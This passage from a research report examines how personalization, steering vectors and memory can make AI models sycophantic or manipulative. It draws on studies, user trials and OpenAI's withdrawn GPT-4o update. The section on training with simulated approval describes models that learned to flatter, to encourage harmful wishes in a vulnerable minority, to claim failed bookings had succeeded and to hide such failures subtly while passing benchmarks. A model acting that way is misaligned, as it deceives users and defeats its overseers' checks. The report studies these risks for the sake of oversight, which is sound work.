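The strength of the push would depend on how much people favor agreement, and the evidence on that is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded responses in three collections of human choices. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The gap seems to depend a lot on who rates the responses and what instructions they get.

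These are averages over many people, whereas a user vector would push the model most strongly toward agreement for the users who reward it most. However, Eldagla and colleagues found that a person's own steering direction hardly helped predict choices in the Community Alignment data. If people differ that little in how much they like agreement, vectors built from their ratings would push toward it by similar amounts, and a shared correction might fix most of the problem.

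Ratings also can't be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This weakens the common view that human ratings taught models to flatter. User vectors remain a concern, because a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has.

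The nearest existing method is UPSHIFT, which builds vectors from a user's corrections. Wang and colleagues assume that a correction makes the user more satisfied on average:

E[R(reply after) − R(reply before)] > 0

Here R is the user's satisfaction with a reply, and E is the average over many corrections. A reply that drops a valid objection can satisfy this condition just as well as one that fixes a mistake, and their tests measured preference rather than sycophancy.

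A feedback loop like the one in the chatbot by Bo and colleagues could reinforce the effect. Its update to the steering strength has roughly this form:

new strength = old strength + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

Here the direction indicates whether the user wants more or less of the trait, and p rescales the result. If the trait were agreement, a user who objected to being corrected would raise its strength. Once the replies flattered her, she would have few complaints, so little would lower it again.

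A provider might not see this happening. The assistant by Xuan and colleagues personalizes entirely on the user's device and doesn't depend on a written memory. This is good for privacy, but it could leave the provider without a central copy of the steering state or a readable note to check.

### Training a model on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user approval can learn behavior worse than agreement, including manipulation and deception. The experiment changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector, and its models are now old, but it is still a useful demonstration of how a model can learn to treat users differently.

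Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers then trained the model toward highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones, and used the new version for the next round of conversations. They chose four uses in which they expected approval and good advice to conflict.

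| Use | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
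| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model began to learn these behaviors within a few rounds, as did Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small minority reward encouragement of their harmful wishes. Each conversation began with background suggesting that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, if they were in the minority, or independent, if they were not. Even when the minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

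A simple calculation shows why training favors this. Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and that out of 100 users, 2 approve only of encouragement and 98 only of honest advice.

| Behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | (98 − 2) / 100 = 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | (2 − 98) / 100 = −0.96 |
| Encouragement for the 2, honest advice for the 98 | 100 / 100 = 1.00 |

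A model would do best by being honest if it had to treat all users alike, but if it can tell them apart, it does better still by exploiting the two. A provider watching the average would see it rise by only 0.04, which looks like a small improvement in quality.

The result held when the background no longer described the minority as gullible, so any detail that correlates with approval of harmful responses might serve as the cue. This makes it harder to protect users by removing obviously sensitive facts from their profiles.

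With user vectors, the model wouldn't need to recognize the person, because the provider's software already keeps each user's data separate. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to get worse with models trained for individual users. But a vector gives much less precise control than training. Averaging rated replies can only strengthen tendencies already present in them, and a single vector can hardly encode a plan such as lying about a failed booking. The danger grows if the provider keeps rebuilding the vector from replies that the previous vector influenced, because a slight tendency could then increase a little each time.

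The experiment's main weakness is that a language model decided what its users would approve of. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice about risky steps unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people reward harmful replies. Providers can't tell from the experiment how large that fraction is.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations.

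The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations before the model trained on them. In one version it looked for harm in general, in another it followed a written set of principles, and in a third it rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-style talk and politics, screening removed many openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave badly from borderline ones that passed.

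In the booking task, screening led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage the user from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This deception is harder to notice, because a traveler with a false confirmation will find out that she has no ticket, but one who has changed her mind may never learn that the tool failed.

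Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 percent of users rewarded bad behavior, the scores didn't differ at all, which makes sense because the benchmark questions contain none of the cues that trigger the behavior. Adding safety training improved the benchmark scores but didn't make the therapy-style replies less harmful.

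The model's written reasoning was of limited help. When the researchers let it think in a private scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified a harmful reply as good for the user. A reader could see from this that something was wrong, but the stated motive may not reflect what produced the answer.

Later work examined milder, more ordinary pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a judge model that scored replies against written criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request for these criteria didn't mention sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it. The social harmony criteria, for instance, favored leaving users' factual errors uncorrected.

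For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one model to express the value and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9 percent in the models trained to express the values and 36.9 percent in those trained to express the opposites. The rate was higher in the first model of every pair, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy, while 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

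A gap of 3 points is small compared with what Williams and colleagues found, probably because their simulated users rewarded harmful replies directly. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, and it hadn't leveled off when training stopped.

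## Trials with people who talked to steered or personalized models

Simulated users can't tire of an assistant or miss it when it's gone, so measuring these effects takes real people and several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with a steered Llama 3.1-70B. Their vector made the model act as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The model joked, claimed to have emotions and life experiences, told users about itself and expressed interest in them.

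The trials tested one shared vector rather than a separate vector for each user. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 prompts, roughly a thousand times as many examples as the woman with the curt emails could supply. They assigned each participant's steering strength at random rather than fitting it to the person. The results therefore show how steering can affect people on average, but not what happens when a provider tunes it to each person.

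### A vector for warmth

Language models wrote the training conversations, each with a warm, relationship-seeking reply and a cold, relationship-avoiding one. If p is the probability of a reply without steering and pᵥ its probability with the vector v added, the vector's preference for warmth is

g(v) = log(pᵥ(warm) / p(warm)) − log(pᵥ(cold) / p(cold))

At each training step, the software randomly added or subtracted the vector, then adjusted it to raise g when adding and lower g when subtracting. One vector can therefore make the model warmer at positive strengths and colder at negative ones. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose from −1 to 1, with no clear loss of coherence.

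Steering was also hard to override. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model to change its style partway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. The model's score for relationship-seeking moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale when a prompt had set the style, but by less than 0.25 when a vector had set it. This is useful in an experiment because participants can't undo their treatment, but in a product it could mean that a user who asks for less friendliness doesn't get it. The test used strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, which are outside the range in the trials, so the weaker vectors used in the trials may be easier to override.

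The researchers had trained the vector only for warmth, but it also changed how often the model agreed with users. The average sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 36.9 percent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 percent at 1.5. A vector built from a warm, chatty person's texts might also make the model somewhat more likely to agree with users.

### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each got a strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed UK policy. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

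The table shows how many points higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
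| Relying on it or wanting its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal matters | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These figures compare warm versions with cold ones, not with the unsteered model, so some of each difference may come from people's reaction to the cold versions.

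Appeal and attachment both peaked when the model was steered toward warmth at a strength of 0.5, and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. Too much emotion from a chatbot may put people off in a similar way.

The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. At those rates, the lead would have vanished after about 30 sessions, but the trial didn't run that long.

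The results for attachment were different. Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, grew by 1.9 points per week across all versions of the model, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Their feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points per week.

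At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent said goodbye. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Averaged over steering strengths, participants said goodbye to the warm versions no more often than to the cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth but also fairly high at the coldest setting. Of those who said goodbye at the coldest setting, 15.8 percent felt worse about the model afterward.

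### One more case of dependency for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's feelings changed over the month. They counted someone as showing a pattern of dependency if that person liked the model less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. Overall, 23 percent of participants fit this pattern. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share from roughly 21 to 25 percent, or about one more person for every 23. The researchers estimated one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of policy with a cold one.

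"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The definition depends only on whether each trend goes up or down, so a very slight change can count. The group may also include people whose sadness rose late in the study because it was ending. The figure is better evidence that liking and attachment can diverge than of how many people would develop a clinical problem.

The conversations brought no lasting benefit that could justify the attachment. After a month, people who had used the warm versions had the same emotional health as those who had used the cold ones. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, which rules out all but a very small effect. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either. People's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

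### Tuning to what people like at once

These results are a warning for any provider that adjusts steering according to users' immediate reactions. A company that compared the versions on the first day would see the 11-point lead and choose warmth before the lead shrank and the attachment grew. Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually train models on ratings of short, single interactions, where warmth looks most attractive.

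The peaks make this worse because liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a strength of about 0.5. A provider that kept raising the strength for as long as users liked the model more could therefore maximize attachment without aiming to. Models may already be moving that way. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own steered model at a strength of 0.28.

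Steering can also change the preferences that a provider later measures. Using a warm version for a month made people more interested in AI companionship, but a single session had no clear effect on that interest a month later. Such a change would reinforce the feedback loop in a system that keeps rebuilding user vectors.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a related drawback in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, sycophantic AI gave users immediate emotional support but also changed how they approached their closest relationships. A rating at the end of a chat can't measure that change.

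Fitting the steering strength to each person might make these effects larger or smaller. A survey before the trials had divided the participants into those who were fairly open to humanlike AI (56 percent) and those who were more skeptical (44 percent). A fitted system might choose the strength that makes each person most attached to it, or it might give the skeptics a plain, businesslike assistant.

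The trials show that a single vector can change how people feel about an assistant and what they believe about AI in general, but not yet whether it makes people more likely to do what the assistant suggests. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results in a separate paper.

### Memory mattered less than expected

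Half of the participants in the main trial talked to a model with memory. GPT-4o summarized their earlier conversations, and the software added the summaries to the model's input. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their conversations, these participants gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among people whose model had no memory. Memory made people see the model as slightly more like a friend, by 3.0 points, and AI as slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points. It didn't make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it didn't affect well-being.

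One possible reason is that a warm model already feels personal. Among people whose model had no memory, those who talked to a warm version rated it 13 points higher on remembering them.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found something similar at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a long survey, or no personal information. How competent and useful they found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and five days is a short time.

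Memory may still be harmful despite these findings. In the laboratory tests, stored profiles often made models more agreeable. A user may like two assistants equally even if only one tells her when she has a deadline wrong.

### Letting people set their own steering

In a much smaller study, Bo and colleagues did let 14 participants adjust the steering strength to their own taste. Each participant used four versions of a chatbot based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model: one with a slider, one with a calibration step, one that learned from the conversation and one without steering. They rated their tastes from 1 to 10, then chose gifts, vacations, restaurants and recipes.

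In the calibration step, the software shows a person two replies written at different steering strengths, and they say which is better. If the strengths are −50 and 50 and they slightly prefer the second reply, the first strength moves to the midpoint, 0. After two or three rounds, the software takes the average of the two strengths. In this example, the average after one round would be 25.

The table shows the correlation between the chatbots' suggestions and participants' stated tastes, and how many participants said they were most likely to use each version again.

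| Version | Who sets the strength | Match with stated taste | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | The user, at any time | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | The user, by choosing between replies beforehand | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning | The software, from the user's messages | 0.26 | 5 |
| No steering | Nobody | 0.11 | 0 |

Steering looks better than prompting here, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline gave people no help with writing prompts. The significance tests also seem to treat each reply as independent, although the replies came from only 14 people. On average, participants weren't clearly more satisfied with any steered version than with the plain one, and they didn't feel more in control. The only improvement was that they expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better.

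Calibration's high score is also misleading. The steering strength it set had almost no correlation with what the chatbot suggested (0.04). One participant's calibration ended at −75, toward cheap gifts, and the participant had to keep asking for designer brands. Some of the final match may therefore come from people correcting the steering by telling the chatbot what they wanted. They could do this partly because the researchers had picked a model that still responded to prompts while steered. For preferences about cost, the other four models they tested showed no significant response. A user's ability to override a bad vector with prompts seems to depend on the model and the steering strength, and a provider would have to test this.

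In interviews, participants disagreed about how much control they wanted. Some liked adjusting the slider and using words for everything else. Others found it more natural to let the software work out their tastes as they talked. But one person felt judged when the chatbot displayed a preference it had inferred wrongly, and others wanted to edit what it had learned. Participants also disagreed about how long a preference should last. One wanted to keep work and personal settings separate, and another wasn't sure that a chatbot should remember preferences at all.

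Numbers didn't always help. One participant ignored the percentage that showed what the chatbot had learned, and another pointed out that the chatbot might interpret a word on the slider differently from the user. These scales at least had names, whereas a slider for a user vector could only increase or decrease something that nobody has described.

### Personalized persuasion compared with generic persuasion

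A separate group of trials measured whether personalization helps a model change someone's mind, which none of the studies above did. These trials gave models information about people as text. Research on this is recent, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalized its messages.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* was an early test in which GPT-4 wrote political messages for people with particular characteristics. These messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, regardless of how many characteristics it used. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that better models or other methods might still show an effect.

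The largest trial found that personalization made models slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They personalized the models in three ways: by putting a person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, by training models on personal data, and by using a reward model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than 1 point to the change in opinion on a 100-point scale.

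Two smaller trials seem to show much larger effects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI always argued for a ranking chosen in advance. It matched its style of speaking to some people's personalities, framed its arguments around other people's backgrounds and values, and did both or neither for the rest.

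*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written appeals for donations. The table shows the main results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trial | Comparison | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Models without personal data, which shifted opinions by 8.5 points | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human opponents without personal data | Odds of greater agreement 81% higher (26% to 161%) |
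| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | GPT-4 without personal data | Odds 49% higher (−3% to 128%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, arguments | Arguments not fitted to the person | Odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking 2.04 times as high (1.23 to 3.38) |
| Rahman and colleagues, style | Style not matched to the person | No reliable change |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Generic appeals | Higher donations in one study, not in the other |

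### Why the trials disagree

The best-known figure, the 81 percent from Salvi and colleagues, compares a personalized AI with a human, so it combines the effect of personal data with GPT-4's general debating ability. Salvi and colleagues also originally reported that personalized GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the generic version, but they withdrew that claim in the *Author Correction* of September 2026 because of a calculation error. The estimate still favors personalization, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

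Sample size explains a good deal. For a reasonable chance of detecting an average difference δ between two groups, a trial needs about

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If opinion changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an assumption for illustration, detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 35,000 people per group. A trial with 150 per group could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Small trials will therefore usually miss an effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, and when they do reach significance, they tend to overestimate it.

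But sample size can't easily explain the result from Rahman and colleagues, where 59 percent of people reconsidered their ranking after hearing arguments that fit them, compared with 35 percent after hearing arguments that didn't. The type of decision probably matters, because someone's age and values affect which investment suits them but not the facts about a public policy. The researchers had also picked stocks that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, so participants had no obviously correct answer to stick to. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that people may also pay more attention to a message set in a context that matters to them.

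In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals written for a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic ones. The researchers think personalization worked better in their second study because the people who created the messages were more like the people who received them. An average over many users may therefore hide gains for those a model profiles accurately and losses for those it profiles inaccurately.

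Studies also measure different things. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four positive studies of ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles, and contrasts them with another study in which personalization added little to a good generic message. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the positive results include people's ratings of how persuasive a message was and their willingness to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates such ratings from actual changes of attitude, because research on conversational style has found that an agent can gain trust and empathy without changing what people give.

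A chatbot can persuade people without a profile by responding to their objections, which may leave less for a profile to add. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to its effect, about five times as much as personalization. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.6, which told people what their donations would achieve. The share who donated was 6 percentage points higher than with professional fundraisers. But persuasive models were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A provider that checked only its personalization would miss this drop in accuracy.

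The result about style is the most relevant to user vectors. Rahman and colleagues used prompts to change how the AI spoke, which is close to what a vector built from someone's emails would do, and found no reliable effect on decisions. With 240 people, they could have missed a modest effect. The version that changed decisions used facts about a person's life, which a provider can put in a memory much more easily than in a vector. If the woman with the curt emails asked for investment advice, the notes about her age and values would probably affect her decision more than the short sentences would.

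A user might not notice the influence in time to resist it, and might not blame the assistant for it. People in the stock trial who received arguments tailored to them said they felt more influenced, but they rated the AI no differently for trustworthiness, correctness or quality. A provider that tracked only satisfaction would have missed the change in its users' decisions.

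## What is known of personalization in deployed assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can use what a person told them in earlier conversations. Their makers say the assistants do this by selecting text about the person and adding it to the model's input, much as researchers added profiles in the laboratory tests of flattery.

Personalization in deployed assistants changes often. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that learns from past chats, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the software now revises its notes as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" later becomes a record of a trip already taken. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and, under some replies, a list of sources. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can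 omit details, and the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

Claude keeps its memory as short files, one for each topic. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that users can read, edit or delete every file. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Claude does not save some facts, such as immigration status, even if the user asks it to, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

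If users connect their accounts, Gemini can search their Gmail, photos, YouTube history, and search history. One person's emails and photos can exceed the million tokens Gemini 3 accepts as input, often by orders of magnitude. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) calls the solution "context packing", which means finding the relevant pieces and condensing them to fit. Microsoft describes a simpler arrangement for 365 Copilot, which automatically saves key information from chats and draws inferences from the chat history.

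| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of personal context | Chats, saved notes, files, connected apps | Chats and tasks done for the user | Chats, connected Google apps |
| What the user can read | A summary and some sources | Every saved topic | Usually a reference to the source used |
| Style settings | Written instructions, personalities, four adjustable traits | Written instructions, styles | Written instructions |
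| Ways to avoid stored context | Unpersonalized temporary chat | Chat with memory off, or incognito chat | Setting for one chat, or a button to redo a reply |

### Settings for tone

The woman with the curt emails could choose ChatGPT's "Efficient" personality, one of six alternatives to the default, but this might not shorten her drafts. OpenAI says that when a user asks for an email, ChatGPT follows the instructions and context, not necessarily the chosen personality. She would do better to write an instruction. In Claude she could create a style from her own writing, which is the closest these products come to the case of the ten emails. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* mentions this option but doesn't explain how it works.

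ChatGPT users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to "More", "Default" or "Less". Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these controls to December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth should make the tone more neutral but leave answers as long and complete as before.

OpenAI also says that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change the safety rules it follows. OpenAI is promising a global norm for the rules themselves, but not for how reliably the model follows them. The conciseness vector that Li and Kasneci tested made unsafe answers more common even though nobody had changed any rule. A personality setting may have no such effect, but OpenAI would need to compare refusal rates across settings to know.

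Some of the faults that Google reports would also affect user vectors. In Venkatachary's example, someone buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets suggestions for heavy metal concerts. Similarly, if the woman drafted three of her ten emails for her boss, the average would include her boss's style. Gemini also relies too heavily on true facts, as when it fills a trip to Australia with coffee shops because the user likes them. It sometimes fails to apply a correction, so a person who has said they don't usually eat steak may get another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

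### Software that can steer each request

As of December 2026, none of these descriptions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mentions steering vectors. The companies may still use them, because help pages mostly explain what a feature does, not how it works. For example, the three positions of ChatGPT's warmth setting could correspond to negative, zero and positive steering strengths. But the setting could also work by adding a sentence to the prompt, which fits better with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style". Even if the setting does use a vector, it is probably the same one for all users.

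Tools for applying user vectors exist. Companies run models on inference engines, programs designed to answer many requests quickly and cheaply. A popular open-source engine, vLLM, doesn't normally let operators read or change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does. The operator sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file, and each request can override these settings. A provider could therefore look up each user's vector and send it with their message.

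Speed had been an obstacle to steering, because engines save time by replaying a fixed sequence of graphics-processor operations. Version 1 of the plug-in, from November 2026, builds steering into that sequence, and Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown. Their example vector helps a model follow instructions rather than imitate one person's style, and they don't report a test with thousands of different vectors at once. A company that runs its own model on its own software could make similar changes without the plug-in. So a lack of suitable software is no longer a good reason to assume that nobody steers for individual users, though the software's existence isn't evidence that anybody does.

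### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories that ChatGPT stores about its users. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their chat records under EU data protection law and donated them to the study. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 users. In conversations that produced any memories, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

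ChatGPT created 96 percent of the memory entries without being asked, based on a search of users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which appeared in only 84 cases. The search may have missed some requests, because the terms the researchers list are all English and 60 percent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion. The result is a little surprising because OpenAI describes the old saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

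Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the content, and it found psychological information in 52 percent of the entries. Nearly three quarters of those entries recorded desires, though, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14 percent recorded emotions. Still, a manipulative assistant could exploit a few of them. One entry recorded a person's fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that someone relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to doctors and little money.

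About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, most often names. Seven percent contained data in categories the law specially protects, usually about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These shares are approximate, because on a sample of 100 entries GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched the human annotators' only 74 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time. GPT-4o's psychological labels were more reliable, matching the annotators' 93 percent of the time.

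Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of the memories were grounded in what users had said. Their measure counts shared words, so a false memory can score well. If a user writes "I hate long emails" and the assistant stores "I love long emails", three of the four words match. The comparison text also included earlier memories, so a mistake in one could count as support for a later entry. When they compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 percent.

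In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history. It classified 77 percent as stated directly or fairly paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for similar bands.

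The study covers the older system, in which each memory entry followed a particular message. The current system combines many conversations in the background, so outsiders would find it harder to trace a memory to its source. In describing the new system, OpenAI reports on three goals: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying up to date. Avoiding sycophancy isn't one of them, though the company may test for it separately.

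### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

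The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that guide training. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the scores are

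honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The honest reply still scores higher. Now suppose another change adds 0.03 to the flattering reply's score. Without the ratings, the honest reply would still be well ahead, at 0.80 to 0.63. With them, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.71, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The laboratory tests, most of them done later, suggest a larger effect in some models but not all.

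OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

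OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kirk and colleagues' trials point to the same danger, since people rated the warm versions of their model much higher only at first. OpenAI's remedies included more personalization, such as a choice of personalities, on the grounds that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. This makes some sense, because a user who chooses a blunt personality has made a decision she can see and reverse, unlike one whose ratings gradually change the model.

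The update changed the weights of one model that everyone used, so we can't infer from it what user vectors would do. But it failed in public and all at once, which helped the company notice within days. If separate vectors drifted toward flattery for one user in fifty, at different times, there would be no single release to blame or roll back.

### What outsiders can't observe

Outsiders can see an assistant's replies but not its activations. Dash and colleagues could study memory because the memory entries were written as sentences in users' records. They would have learned far less from a user vector in the same records.

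Users can make some comparisons themselves. The "Try without personalization" button in Google's Gemini rewrites a reply without using past chats, instructions or connected apps. If the woman asks whether her complaint is ready to send, and only the unpersonalized reply mentions that the deadline was the 14th, the comparison has been useful to her. But she can't be sure that personalization caused the difference, because models generate text partly at random and two replies to the same question often differ.

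To separate an effect from chance, someone would have to repeat the comparison many times. Suppose an assistant flatters a user in 30 percent of its replies without personalization and 40 percent with it. By the same rule of thumb as for the persuasion trials, detecting this takes about

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.10² ≈ 360

replies of each kind, where p is the average rate and δ the difference. Researchers could collect that many from a group of volunteers, but this would give an average for the group and could miss a few people whom the assistant flatters a great deal.

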